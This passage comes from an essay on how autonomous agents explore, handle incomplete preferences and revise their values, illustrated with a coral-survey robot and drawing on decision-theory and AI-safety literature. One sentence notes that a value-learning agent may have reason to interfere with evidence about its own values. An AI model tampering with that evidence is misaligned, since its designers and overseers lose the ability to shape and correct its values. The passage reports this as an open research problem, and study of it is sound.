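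### The danger of trying everything

Some agents seek reward but explore like the information-seeking agent. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. In any computable world, both agents eventually do about as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, a property called asymptotic optimality. BayesExp does so on average over its lifetime, while Inq's expected future reward itself approaches the best possible.

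The phrase "from wherever they have ended up" matters because an agent that destroys itself on its first step also meets the definition. Cohen and colleagues later proved that an agent with this guarantee will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated if the true world offers no course of action that leads to near-maximal reward for ever.

Their proof first shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has driven into a cave five times and found nothing. In some computable world, the sixth visit brings maximal reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen rules that world out. An agent that never went back would fail in that world, so a guarantee that covers every computable world requires it to return. The same reasoning applies after any number of visits.

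Even a small risk per visit adds up. With a 1% chance of destruction per visit, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 visits and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. It can avoid eventual destruction only by losing the ability to bring it about, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

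The theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that seeks only information. Such an agent has no reward to maximise, and it loses interest in the cave once it expects to learn little there. But it also has to learn what is dangerous, and sometimes it can do so only by taking the risk.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help. Because the mentor chooses the exploratory actions, exploration is only as safe as the mentor. A marine biologist would be a good mentor for the survey robot near coral, but perhaps not near an unexploded mine.

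Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and removed the agent's goals. They call their proposal Scientist AI, the name Campolo had used for his artificial researcher in 2021. It consists of a model that generates theories to explain data and a system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both give explicit estimates of uncertainty. People could ask it which experiment would be most informative, but it is designed to have no goal of getting the experiment done. This proposal is closer to Campolo's Scientist AI than to his knowledge-seeking agent, whose beliefs affect what it wants and does.

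### A drive without the rest of the agent

The entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are fixed-goal designs. Each gives every possible history a single number, so its preferences are complete, and nothing it learns changes the scoring. According to Aslanides and colleagues, their implementations differ from that of a reward-seeking agent only in the utility function. If the survey robot's units of knowledge were bits of information, an information-seeking agent in its place would give the reef a weight of 0, so it would choose B over A+ and destroy the coral for two more units.

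Campolo's starting preference is much weaker, because it applies only when all else is equal and so doesn't rank B above A+. His agent therefore has gaps in its preferences that these models leave out, although they describe its drive for knowledge well. The drive and the gaps together can produce behaviour that neither would produce alone, such as turning down free information.

### Why free information normally helps

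In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent with one utility function. Let e be what the agent might learn and EU(a | e) the expected utility of act a once it has learned e. Then

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

On the left, the agent learns e and then picks the best act. On the right, it picks one act in advance and sticks to it whatever e turns out to be. An agent that learns e can still take the act it would have chosen without learning e, so learning can't leave it worse off on average.

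The sonar shows how this works for the robot with a single weight of 4 on the reef. Without the sonar, the robot crosses the reef, for an expected utility of 9.2. With free use of the sonar, it goes round after an echo, which is worth 8, and crosses after silence, which is worth about 9.89. Its expected utility is then 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 9.89 = 9.32, an increase of 0.12.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get the information, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The last assumption can fail for an agent with incomplete preferences, because there may be no act that it ranks highest.

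### A free look that costs a unit

Suppose the survey robot, with its range of weights from 1 to 5, has to pass through a channel. A reef lies on either the east or the west side, with equal probability. The robot can take the western route, X, or the eastern route, Y. Driving over the reef damages it but yields more data:

| | Reef in the east | Reef in the west |
|---|---|---|
| X, the western route | (1, intact) | (6, damaged) |
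| Y, the eastern route | (3, damaged) | (2, intact) |

Before the robot knows where the reef is, X has an expected value of 3.5 + 0.5w and Y has an expected value of 2.5 + 0.5w. X is better by one unit at every weight, so the robot prefers it.

Now suppose the robot can check where the reef is before choosing, with no penalty for looking. If the reef is in the east, X is worth 1 + w and Y is worth 3, so Y is better at a weight of 1 and X is better at a weight of 5. If the reef is in the west, X is worth 6 and Y is worth 2 + w, so X is better at a weight of 1 and Y is better at a weight of 5. The robot therefore can't rank the two routes wherever the reef is, and it may take Y in either case. On average, that leaves it one unit worse off than if it had taken X without looking.

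Tossing a fair coin between the routes after looking doesn't solve the problem, because the robot's expected value is then 3 + 0.5w, still half a unit less than X at every weight. If the robot can foresee this, it should prefer not to look, and even give up almost half a unit of knowledge to avoid looking.

The drive for knowledge doesn't necessarily change that. Looking reveals which of two equally likely worlds is real, so it always gains one bit of information, and a purely information-seeking agent would look if it had nothing better to learn. Suppose the survey robot counts the location of the reef as 0.3 units of knowledge. Looking and tossing a coin is then worth 3.3 + 0.5w, which is still less than X. Campolo's preference for more knowledge, all else being equal, doesn't apply here, because looking also changes what the robot will do.

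A robot that wants more knowledge, all else being equal, has a good reason to prefer X before it finds the reef. Over many such channels, X and Y would each spare about half the reefs, and X would yield one more unit of knowledge per channel on average. One could still object that perhaps the robot should drop the preference now, since it knows it will no longer prefer X once it finds the reef, but doing so would mean giving up that extra knowledge without sparing more reefs on average.

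### Choosing a plan before looking

Looking doesn't take away any option the robot had. It adds two new plans, one that always avoids the reef and one that always drives over it:

| Plan | At w = 1 | At w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Take X, with or without looking | 4 | 6 |
| Look, then avoid the reef | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Look, then drive over the reef | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Look, then take Y either way | 3 | 5 |

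Good's theorem still holds for any one weight. Looking would gain half a unit for a robot with a weight of 1, which could then always drive over the reef, and for a robot with a weight of 5, which could then always avoid it. For weights between 2 and 4, looking makes no difference because X remains the best plan.

The robot with a range of weights loses only if it applies different weights to the two cases. Taking Y makes sense only at weights of 2 or less when the reef is in the east, and only at weights of 4 or more when it is in the west. No single weight supports both choices, so a robot that would take Y either way gives the reef more weight in the west than in the east.

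The robot can avoid this problem by choosing a whole plan before it looks and then keeping to it. Petersen's rule for avoiding money pumps works this way, dropping any plan that was worse than another at an earlier point. Here the rule drops the plan of taking Y whatever the robot finds, and keeps the other three. The robot can then look without risk, because none of the remaining plans is worse than taking X.

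Sticking to the plan should be easy, because the robot will never prefer to break it. Someone who plans to skip dessert has to resist temptation when the trolley arrives, but the robot will have no preference between X and Y after it has looked. It only needs to remember its plan and have a rule to follow it. Bewley's inertia assumption would also prevent the loss if the robot were already heading west, because the robot would stay on X, but it would then gain nothing from looking.

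Thornley's rule, never to choose an option worse than one already turned down, fails here if the robot applies it to single options. Suppose the robot passes up X to look, and finds the reef in the east. Driving over the reef is worth 3, which is less than the 3.5 + 0.5w it expected from X. Taking X now is worth 1 + w, which is less than 3.5 + 0.5w at every weight below 5 and never more at any weight. The rule would forbid both routes because the news was bad. The rule has to compare plans made before the news, as Petersen's does.

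Gustafsson could object, as he does to other backward-looking rules, that once the robot has found the reef in the east, its plan for a western reef shouldn't matter. The robot's memory of its plan is also harder to check from outside than a memory of rejected options. Someone watching a single trip sees what the robot did on one side of the channel, but not what it would have done on the other. They would need to see its plan, or watch many trips, to know whether it is avoiding the loss.

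### When the gap is in the beliefs

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) whether a rational agent would ever pay not to receive free information. An agent that maximises expected utility with one ordinary probability distribution wouldn't. They found cases where an agent would pay in less standard theories, including some that let an agent hold a set of probability distributions.

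The robot can illustrate this even with a single weight of 4. Suppose the probability that the coral is brittle is exactly 0.4, so crossing is worth 8.4 and going round is worth 8. The robot has a new sonar that reports "brittle" or "hardy", but nobody has calibrated it, and it may even be wired backwards. The chance that a report is correct could be anything from 10% to 90%, and it is the same for both kinds of coral.

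If the sonar reports "brittle", the probability that the coral is brittle could be from about 0.07, if the sonar is usually wrong, to 0.86, if it is usually right. If it reports "hardy", the range is the same. Either report replaces an exact probability with a wide range, which statisticians call dilation. The value of crossing could then be anything from about 6.6 to 9.7, so the robot can no longer rank crossing against going round.

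The loss again depends on the choice rule. Gamma-maximin, a cautious rule, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A robot using it would go round after either report and get 8 units of knowledge. It can expect 8.4 if it ignores the sonar, so it would give up as much as 0.4 units to keep the sonar switched off. As in the channel, it could avoid this loss by deciding in advance to cross regardless of what the sonar reports.

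Someone who saw the robot refuse a free report could rule out the standard maximiser of Good's theorem, but couldn't tell whether the gap came from its beliefs or its values. Giving the robot more facts could distinguish the two cases. If the gap came from its beliefs, testing the sonar on reefs of a known type would narrow the range of possible error rates and make the reports useful. The robot in the channel already knows exactly where the reef is once it has looked, so learning more about the seabed wouldn't close its gap. It would have to learn something about its own values, or change them.

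## Narrowing down values the agent already considers possible

The mildest way for an agent to revise its values is to select among values it already considers possible. The survey robot might start out unsure whether an intact reef is worth one unit of knowledge or five. It could look for evidence about which is right, but that evidence would not make it care about anything new.

AI researchers call such an agent a value learner. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving an agent a set of possible utility functions, each with a probability that the agent updates as it gains experience. According to *Value learning*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, he wanted an alternative to simple reinforcement learning because an agent that maximises specific rewards can neglect what the rewards were meant to represent. In economics, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot had introduced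 a similar idea, "adaptive utility", in the 1970s for people unsure of their own preferences. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, found that it had received little attention since.

Dewey's agent scores an action a at

Value(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes up to some time horizon, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a. P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function, given that history. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the values it would find probable at the end of that future.

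Suppose the robot thinks weights of 1 and 5 for an intact reef are equally likely. If it has to choose now between A+ (four units of knowledge and an intact reef) and B (six units and a damaged reef), it takes A+, which is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7, over B, which is worth 6. If it can learn the right weight first, it will choose B when the weight is 1, for a value of 6, and A+ when the weight is 5, for a value of 9. The average is 7.5, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as half a unit of knowledge to learn the weight. Good's theorem about free information also applies when the robot is learning about values rather than coral.

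The robot gets this result only because it judges the plan by its future probabilities. If it used today's average weight of 3 instead, A+ would be worth 7 and B would be worth 6. After learning the weight, it would take each option half the time, for an average of 6.5, so it would rather take A+ without learning anything.

Most evidence about values is weaker than a direct answer. Suppose the right weight depends on what the research station that owns the robot cares about, and the robot finds a record of how an earlier crew dealt with a reef in its way. A crew from a station with a weight of 5 would have made a long detour 90% of the time, and one from a station with a weight of 1 would have done so 30% of the time. If the record shows a detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher weight from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The average weight rises to 4, and A+ is worth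 8. If the crew drove straight over the coral, the average weight falls to 1.5, A+ is worth only 5.5, and the robot takes B, which is worth 6. Before reading the record, the robot can expect 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, which is 0.2 units more than it could expect without the record.

Rewards can be more precise evidence than records. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), each utility function implies an exact reward for each state of the world, so a single reward rules out every function that implies a different one. If the robot received a reward of 8 for A (three units and an intact reef), it would know that the weight was 5. It would learn nothing from a reward of 6 for B, because B is worth 6 at either weight. All this assumes that the agent doesn't interfere with the evidence. An agent that already has values may have a reason to interfere, a problem that Armstrong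 analyses in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015).

### A fixed goal, one level up

An agent can be unsure which values are right and still have complete preferences. If it considers the possible weights equally likely, they average to 3, so it ranks A and B equal at 6 and A+ above both.

Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, illustrates the point with a coin tossed inside a sealed box. The agent's utility function is U₁ if the coin landed heads and U₂ if tails. Explosives then destroy the box. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave as if it had the single utility function 0.5·U₁ + 0.5·U₂, which for the robot is k + 3i.

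A value learner that can still learn which utility function is right also has a single utility function, but over whole histories. The second half of Dewey's formula, Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h), assigns each history one number, V(h), and the agent maximises the expected value of V. Evidence can change which weight the robot thinks is right, but it can't change V, which already accounts for any evidence the robot might receive. The value learner is therefore a fixed-goal design whose goal is to maximise V. The robot's switch from A+ to B after reading the crew's record is a change of plan, like its turn away from the reef after the sonar echo, and someone who knew V could have predicted it.

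The rule that connects evidence to values determines what the agent will want to investigate. In another of the entry's examples, Yudkowsky imagines an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he didn't. This agent has a reason to study political history, at least if it can choose something worth €9 instead of the cake. The mathematics allows even a silly rule like this one, so the designer has to specify which facts are evidence about values.

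This is a problem for formalising Campolo's agent as a value learner, because Campolo wanted no specific values written in beyond those about knowledge. A designer who tells the robot to treat a crew's detours, but not the colour of their boat, as evidence about what matters has already written in much more than that.

### Choosing the odds and the scale

The robot's complete preferences also depend on the odds it starts with. If the probability of a weight of 5 is q, the average weight is 1 + 4q. The robot prefers A+ to B if q is above one quarter, and A to B if q is above one half. If it accepted every value of q from 0 to 1, it would again accept every average weight from 1 to 5, and its preferences would have the same gaps as before.

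Assigning a probability also assumes that there is a fact to be right or wrong about. There usually is one when a robot is trying to learn what its owners want. But if knowledge and coral have no common measure, it is hard to see what "a 50% chance that the weight is 5" could mean.

Averaging also requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the robot's decision. So far, both of its utility functions have counted a unit of knowledge as 1. Suppose they count an intact reef as 1 instead. The function with a weight of 1 stays the same, k + i, but the function with a weight of 5 becomes k/5 + i:

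| Option | Average with knowledge as the unit, k + 3i | Average with reefs as the unit, 0.6k + i |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2.8 |
| A+ | 7 | 3.4 |
| B | 6 | 3.6 |

Dividing a utility function by 5 doesn't change the preferences it represents, and the odds are still even, but the robot now takes B. The two averages represent the same uncertainty differently. With knowledge as the unit, the robot is sure how much knowledge matters and unsure how much reefs matter, and with reefs as the unit, the reverse is true.

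Economists know this as the problem of comparing utility between people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give an example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, where we can't tell from utility functions alone whether Alice's preference between coffee and tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference between beer and vodka. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, count utilities as comparable when they share a unit of measurement, and show that choosing a compatible unit fixes each function except for an added constant. The robot's designer therefore has to supply a shared unit, but this result doesn't settle whether that unit should be knowledge or reefs.

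Some pairs of values have no obvious common unit. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that a linear exchange rate between total wellbeing and average wellbeing makes no conceptual sense, and that one can easily far outweigh the other.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend rescaling the functions so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how widely a function's scores are spread. They argue that this is the best way to give the functions equal influence. Suppose A+ and B are the only options. B scores 1 more than A+ at a weight of 1, and A+ scores 3 more than B at a weight of 5. Rescaling makes those leads equal, so the options tie if the robot considers both weights equally likely. Adding A changes the spreads, and the robot then prefers A+ to B, as though it had a weight of about 2.6, even though A is worse than A+ at every weight.

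The designer could calculate the variance over a fixed list of outcomes, but would then have to justify the list. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong notes that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one function dictate the result will have this dependence on irrelevant options. He worked on the problem with the same three philosophers and wrote that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

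A designer can also limit averaging to theories that share a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) follows MacAskill in combining comparable moral theories into one "virtual" theory and handling the rest separately. A robot built this way could average its weights on the reef but handle a rule against ever touching coral separately. It might then have gaps in its preferences again, unless a further procedure, such as a vote, settled conflicts between the averaged weights and the rule.

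### Splitting options more finely

London and Mohseni describe a different way for the agent to clarify its values, by thinking about its options in more detail. They use Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, in which acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions. The agent can therefore assign a probability and a utility to both "the robot crosses the reef" and "the coral is brittle". It can also split any proposition into more specific ones. For example, it can split crossing the reef into crossing at high tide and crossing at low tide. The utility of crossing is then the average of the two versions' utilities, weighted by how likely each version is if the robot crosses.

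A real agent starts with coarse descriptions because it hasn't thought of every distinction. London and Mohseni model refinement as splitting an option A into two versions that the agent can choose between. Beforehand, it doesn't know what utilities u₁ and u₂ it will assign to them, or the probability p that doing A would mean doing the first version. But its expectations have to satisfy a reflection condition:

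U₀(A) = E[p · u₁ + (1 − p) · u₂]

U₀(A) is the utility the agent currently assigns to A, and E is its expectation over the possible results of thinking further. The agent can expect its valuation of A to change, but not in any particular direction. If it expected to value A more highly after reflection, it should already value A more highly. The value learner meets an equivalent condition automatically. Before the robot reads the crew's record, its expected future weight is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3, the same as its current weight.

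London and Mohseni prove that if an agent meets this condition, refining one of its best options into two versions has positive expected value, as long as thinking uses up nothing the agent values and the two versions are certain to differ in value. Before refinement, the agent values the option at the weighted average it expects across the two versions. Afterward, it can pick the better version, which is always worth more than that average.

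For example, suppose the robot values crossing the reef at 8 and going round at 7. It thinks that if it considered the tides, it would distinguish two ways of crossing, and would be equally likely to value them at 11 and 7 or at 7.5 and 6.5. If the two ways are equally likely, crossing is worth 9 on average in the first case and 7 in the second. These average to 8, the current value, so the reflection condition holds. If the robot can instead choose the better crossing, it gets 11 or 7.5, which average 9.25. It could still get 7.5, which is less than the 8 it expected.

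If each round of thinking has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink over time, London and Mohseni advise stopping when the next gain would be smaller than the cost.

The main illustration is an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. Each values sharing it exactly as much as fighting over it, because both assume that any gain for one is a loss for the other. Then they think about why they want it. The arborist wants the seeds, and the baker wants the rind for its zest. Sharing now splits into two options, one where each gets the part they want and one where each gets the part the other wants. For both of them, the first is better than a fight and the second is worse.

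London and Mohseni generalise this to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that if one player refines an option, both can expect to gain at the best equilibrium. They assume that refinement changes the two players' payoffs independently, which often seems reasonable in trade or diplomacy. The assumption fails in chess, where any newly discovered move that helps one player still hurts the other.

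### What the theorem assumes

The gain in these examples comes from having more options, not from a change in what anyone cares about. The arborist wanted seeds all along. If the robot couldn't control when it crossed, then after thinking about the tides it would value crossing at either 9 or 7, and going round at 7. It would never have a reason to change its plan, so thinking would gain it nothing. A robot with a permanent weight of 4 could benefit from the theorem as much as Campolo's agent could. The value learner's half-unit gain was different because its options stayed the same and it learned how to value them.

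The reflection condition also excludes many ordinary changes of values. A child may correctly predict that she will care less about toys at thirty, but that is no reason for her to care less about them now. Campolo compared his agent's development to growing up, which involves some predictable changes of this kind. London and Mohseni set such changes aside and apply their results to commitments that an agent already endorses and can specify more precisely.

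Completeness is the assumption that matters most for an agent with gaps in its preferences. London and Mohseni's first axiom is that the agent can rank all the propositions under consideration. It has a complete ranking of coarse options before refinement and of finer ones afterwards. The proof relies on completeness when the agent picks the better version.

Without completeness, the gain can turn into a loss. Suppose the robot accepts every weight w from 1 to 5 and can survey a cove or a bay. Surveying the bay yields three units of knowledge and leaves half its reef intact, so it is worth 3 + 0.5w. The robot hasn't thought through the cove. If it did, it would be equally likely to find that every way of surveying it yields about two units with an intact reef, or about five units with a damaged one. The cove is therefore worth 3.5 + 0.5w, half a unit more than the bay at every weight, and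 the reflection condition also holds at each weight.

But once the robot has thought about the cove, it can't rank the cove against the bay in either case. The bay is worth 3.5 to 5.5, while an intact reef with two units is worth 3 to 7 and a damaged reef with five units is always worth 5. If the robot's choice rule then sends it to the bay, it loses half a unit on average by thinking. As in the channel example, it could avoid the loss by choosing a plan in advance and following it.

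London and Mohseni treat agents with unreconciled values as a separate case. They consider an agent with two values that have no agreed weights, one favouring option A and the other favouring not doing A. Refining A may reveal a version that is best on both values, which the agent can then choose without deciding how much either value matters.

The robot could find such a version in a route along the edge of the reef, which it expects to yield 4.8 units and leave half the reef intact. If it thinks about the tides, it might find that the route yields 6.2 units with an intact reef at high tide and 3.4 units with a damaged reef at low tide. The high-tide route then beats both A+ and B on knowledge and is at least as good as either on the reef, so the robot can choose it even though it still can't rank A+ against B. With less luck, it might find that the route yields 3.8 units with an intact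 reef or 5.8 with a damaged one. A+ is better than the first outcome and B is better than the second, so the robot is no closer to a decision.

The theorem about such cases is weak. It assumes that refinement might reveal an option that is best on both values, and shows only that this has positive probability, which could be tiny. Still, finding such an option is a real alternative to choosing weights. Someone who saw the robot take the high-tide route might think it had decided how much a reef was worth, when it had instead found a route that was best on both values.

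### Shrinking the range without a prior

London and Mohseni contrast their approach with Levi's, in which inquiry into one's values means identifying their relative weights. Levi's approach suggests a simple model of an agent whose preferences become more complete as it learns. The agent starts with a set of utilities, removes those that the evidence rules out, and never assigns probabilities to the rest.

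Suppose the robot studies the station's past decisions. Which gaps close depends on the weights that are left:

| Weights left | A against B | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Unranked | Unranked |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | Unranked | A+ is better |
| 4 to 5 | A is better | A+ is better |
| 1 to 1.5 | B is better | B is better |

With weights from 4 to 5, A is worth 7 to 8 and B is worth 6, so the robot now prefers A. It comes to prefer one option whenever the range no longer extends to both sides of 3, the weight at which A and B tie, even if it hasn't settled on an exact weight.

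Removing weights never reverses a preference. If one option is better at every weight from 1 to 5, it is also better at every weight from 4 to 5. An observer who knows what the robot prefers today can therefore count on those preferences as long as its values change only in this way. The value learner's preferences, however, can reverse. It can always rank A+ and B, but it prefers A+ before it reads the crew's record and may prefer B afterwards.

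The robot needs a rule for when to drop a weight, which is hard to set when evidence is uncertain. A detour by an earlier crew is three times as likely at a weight of 5 as at a weight of 1, which isn't enough to rule out the lower weight. The designer could tell the robot to drop a weight once the evidence is less than a tenth as likely under it as under the best remaining weight. Three independent detours would then be enough to drop the weight of 1, because they are 27 times as likely at 5. But the threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, and the robot can't restore a weight it dropped because of misleading evidence.

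A designer might instead let the robot hold several priors and update each by Bayes' rule. If the probability of a weight of 5 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the average weight ranges from 1.8 to 4.2. After one detour, it ranges from about 2.7 to 4.7. The robot now prefers A+ to B, but because its range has moved up as well as narrowed, its preferences are no longer guaranteed to last. If the robot started with every probability from 0 to 1, no number of detours would change its range, because some prior is always extreme enough to outweigh the evidence.

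A robot with a range of weights and no prior may also lack a reason to study its values. The value learner would give up half a unit of knowledge to learn the right weight. For the other robot, studying its values would only lose survey time at every weight in its range, as would calling the marine biologist for a recommendation. If facts about its own values counted as knowledge, it would have a reason to investigate them, but the designer would then have to decide how many units those facts were worth.

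## Revising values through new concepts and reasoning

Narrowing the range of weights can't help the survey robot with something that none of its utility functions includes. Suppose that on its way round the reef, the robot can catch crabs and clip tissue from them, which leaves the reef intact and yields five units of knowledge. This option, T, is worth 5 + w, one unit more than A+ at every weight, so the robot prefers it. Then the robot notices that the crabs guard their wounds and avoid the place where it caught them, and forms the hypothesis that they feel pain.

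The weights from 1 to 5 apply only to the reef, and the robot now needs a way to weigh pain against knowledge. Let v be the number of units of knowledge it would give up to spare the crabs. If v is below 1, T is still better than A+, and if v is above 1, A+ is better. The robot has never had a value for v, so a revision rule must either supply one or give the robot a way to decide without it.

If the robot had always wanted to avoid causing pain and had just learned that crabs feel it, it would have to change only its plans, as it did after the sonar echo. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, call a preference fundamental if no other preference, together with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. Information can change fundamental preferences too. In one of their examples, an outgoing person loses all interest in social events after a letter brings news of a death,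 although the letter contains no reason to dislike such events.

### Translating old values into a new picture of the world

New concepts can disturb values the robot already has. Peter de Blanc called this problem an "ontological crisis" in 2011. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and a crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model in which those things no longer appear. De Blanc proposed carrying the old utility function over to the new model.

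For example, suppose the robot's old model contains only intact and damaged reefs, while its new model counts how many of a reef's thousand coral colonies are alive. One way to translate between them is to ask how the old model would have classified each state in the new one:

u_new(n) = Σₒ P(o | n) · u_old(o)

Here n is a state in the new model, o is a state in the old one, and P(o | n) is the probability that the old model would have classified n as o. Suppose the old model would have classified a reef with 600 living colonies as intact half the time. With a weight of 4 on an intact reef and four units of knowledge, that state is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The rule takes two models and a utility function and returns a utility function for the new model, but the method of matching states doesn't change.

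Two states that differ only in whether the crabs are in pain correspond to a single old state, so translation gives them the same value and sets v at zero. Translation can also turn old mistakes into values. If the robot used to mistake bleached coral for healthy coral, it will now value bleached coral.

A participant in the informal dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* points out that how often an agent would need such a translation is an empirical question. Even incomplete concepts may be good enough for everything an agent will ever meet. The participant still suspects that these crises, or milder versions of them, are common. A robot that seeks out the unfamiliar would probably keep having them, though one that surveys a single reef for years might stop.

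The information-seeking agents of Orseau and his colleagues can't have this kind of crisis, because they begin with all the hypotheses they will ever consider. Campolo makes a similar point about AIXI. His own agent, by contrast, is meant to learn how to reason and to work out some of its knowledge that way.

### Becoming aware of a new possibility

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, for agents that discover possibilities they had never considered. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to brittle coral and 0.4 to hardy coral, then discovers that soft coral exists and gives it a probability of 0.1. Under their rule, the other two probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.36, so brittle coral is still one and a half times as likely as hardy coral. Ordinary updating also preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities, but it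 removes possibilities instead of adding them. Under reverse Bayesianism, the agent also keeps its utilities for outcomes it already knew about.

Strohmaier and Messerli describe a similar rule from Richard Bradley. An agent keeps its old probabilities and values, conditional on one of the old possibilities being true. The robot still values T at 5 + w if the crabs feel nothing. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they feel pain, and v is 4, then T is worth 5 + w − 2 = 3 + w overall, which is less than A+. The robot has kept all its old values in this conditional form, but its choice has reversed, which can't happen to a robot that only removes weights from its range.

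Neither rule determines how likely the new possibility is or how good or bad its outcomes are, so v remains open. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also argue that reverse Bayesianism is wrong as a general rule, because a new possibility can be relevant to how likely the old ones are. For example, the robot might have thought crabs were equally likely to hide because of the current or because of its own approach. If it then realises that crabs may feel pain, it has a reason to think they are hiding from it, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds even.

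### Reasons that become salient

Franz Dietrich and Christian List explain preference change as a change in which reasons motivate an agent. Their model has a set of properties that could motivate the agent and a fixed ranking of combinations of those properties, which they call the weighing relation. At any time, only some properties are salient. The agent describes each option by its salient properties, then looks up that combination in the ranking.

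For the robot, the properties could be "rich in data", "spares the reef" and "causes no pain". T has the first two and A+ has the last two. Suppose the weighing relation ranks sparing the reef without causing pain above sparing the reef with rich data, and ranks both above just sparing the reef:

| Salient properties | How the robot describes T | How it describes A+ | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
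| Reef only | Spares the reef | Spares the reef | Exactly equal |
| Data and reef | Rich in data, spares the reef | Spares the reef | T |
| Data, reef and pain | Rich in data, spares the reef | Spares the reef, causes no pain | A+ |

Three properties can form only eight sets of salient properties, so the robot can have at most eight different rankings over its lifetime. An observer who knew the weighing relation could list all of these rankings in advance, and could then identify the robot's current ranking just by knowing which properties were salient.

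The robot's weighing relation must have ranked painlessness before the robot thought about pain. This assumption suits someone who has always had a reason and has only now noticed it, but it is harder to apply to a robot whose designer never thought of crabs. Strohmaier and Messerli treat the weighing relation as a kind of preference, and conclude that the model doesn't explain fundamental change. They also doubt that the model covers every change. If a student's weighing relation ranks every combination that includes "lots of mathematics" below having no relevant property at all, no change in salience could make her prefer physics to medicine. But students sometimes come to love mathematics, and no principle of rationality forbids it.

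### Changing as little as possible

Logicians have instead assumed that one preference has changed and asked what should happen to the rest. In Sven Ove Hansson's model, an agent holds several rankings and prefers one option to another only if all the rankings agree, much as the robot does with its weights. The agent can gain or lose a preference or an option. In each case, it adopts the new set of preferences that differs least from the old one. It can also mark some options as "loosened", so that preferences about them change first.

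Suppose the robot ranks T above A+ and A+ above A, and some experience with the crabs makes it prefer A+ to T. Ranking T second reverses one "at least as good as" judgement, while ranking it last reverses two, so the smallest change keeps T above A. Because A yields two units less than T, the robot now acts as if sparing the crabs were worth between one and two units of knowledge.

In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) compares Hansson's model with Bradley's and criticises Bradley's for disregarding information about similarity and incompleteness. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, he also gives reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Revising preferences takes effort, existing ones may have taken a lot of thought to form, and an agent needs some stability to carry out its plans. These are good reasons not to reconsider everything at once, but they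 aren't evidence about how much crabs suffer. If clipping a crab is as bad as losing ten units of knowledge, making the smallest possible change to the agent's preferences would fall far short of the revision needed.

An earlier survey of such logics, also called *Preference Change* (2012), argues that logic can model many kinds of these changes. Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu modelled one kind that can create gaps in an agent's preferences. They treat a suggestion, such as "don't hurt the crabs", as an instruction to delete every judgement that an option violating the suggestion is at least as good as one that follows it. The robot therefore deletes its judgement that T is at least as good as A+. It never judged that A+ was at least as good as T, so the two are now unranked. This means a robot with complete preferences can acquire a gap by revising them. A stronger instruction could rank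 every painless option above every painful one, but the robot would then prefer learning nothing to clipping one crab.

All these logics start from a change that has already happened. Strohmaier and Messerli model whether a change happens, using an agent that is more committed to some preferences than to others. In their example, Doyle and Paris both prefer studying medicine to studying physics, and both witness the death of a patient. The experience pushes each of them towards physics with an intensity of 7. Doyle switches because his commitment to his preference is 6, while Paris stays with medicine because hers is 8. Commitment differs from strength of preference, since a fickle lover can want someone intensely and forget them in a day. To forecast with this model, an observer would have to measure the intensity of an experience without looking at whether it changed anyone's mind, which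 Strohmaier and Messerli admit would be difficult.

None of these models determines how much the crabs' pain should matter to the robot. Hansson's model gives a figure of one to two units, but only because something outside the model has already made the robot prefer A+ to T.

### Campolo's free agent

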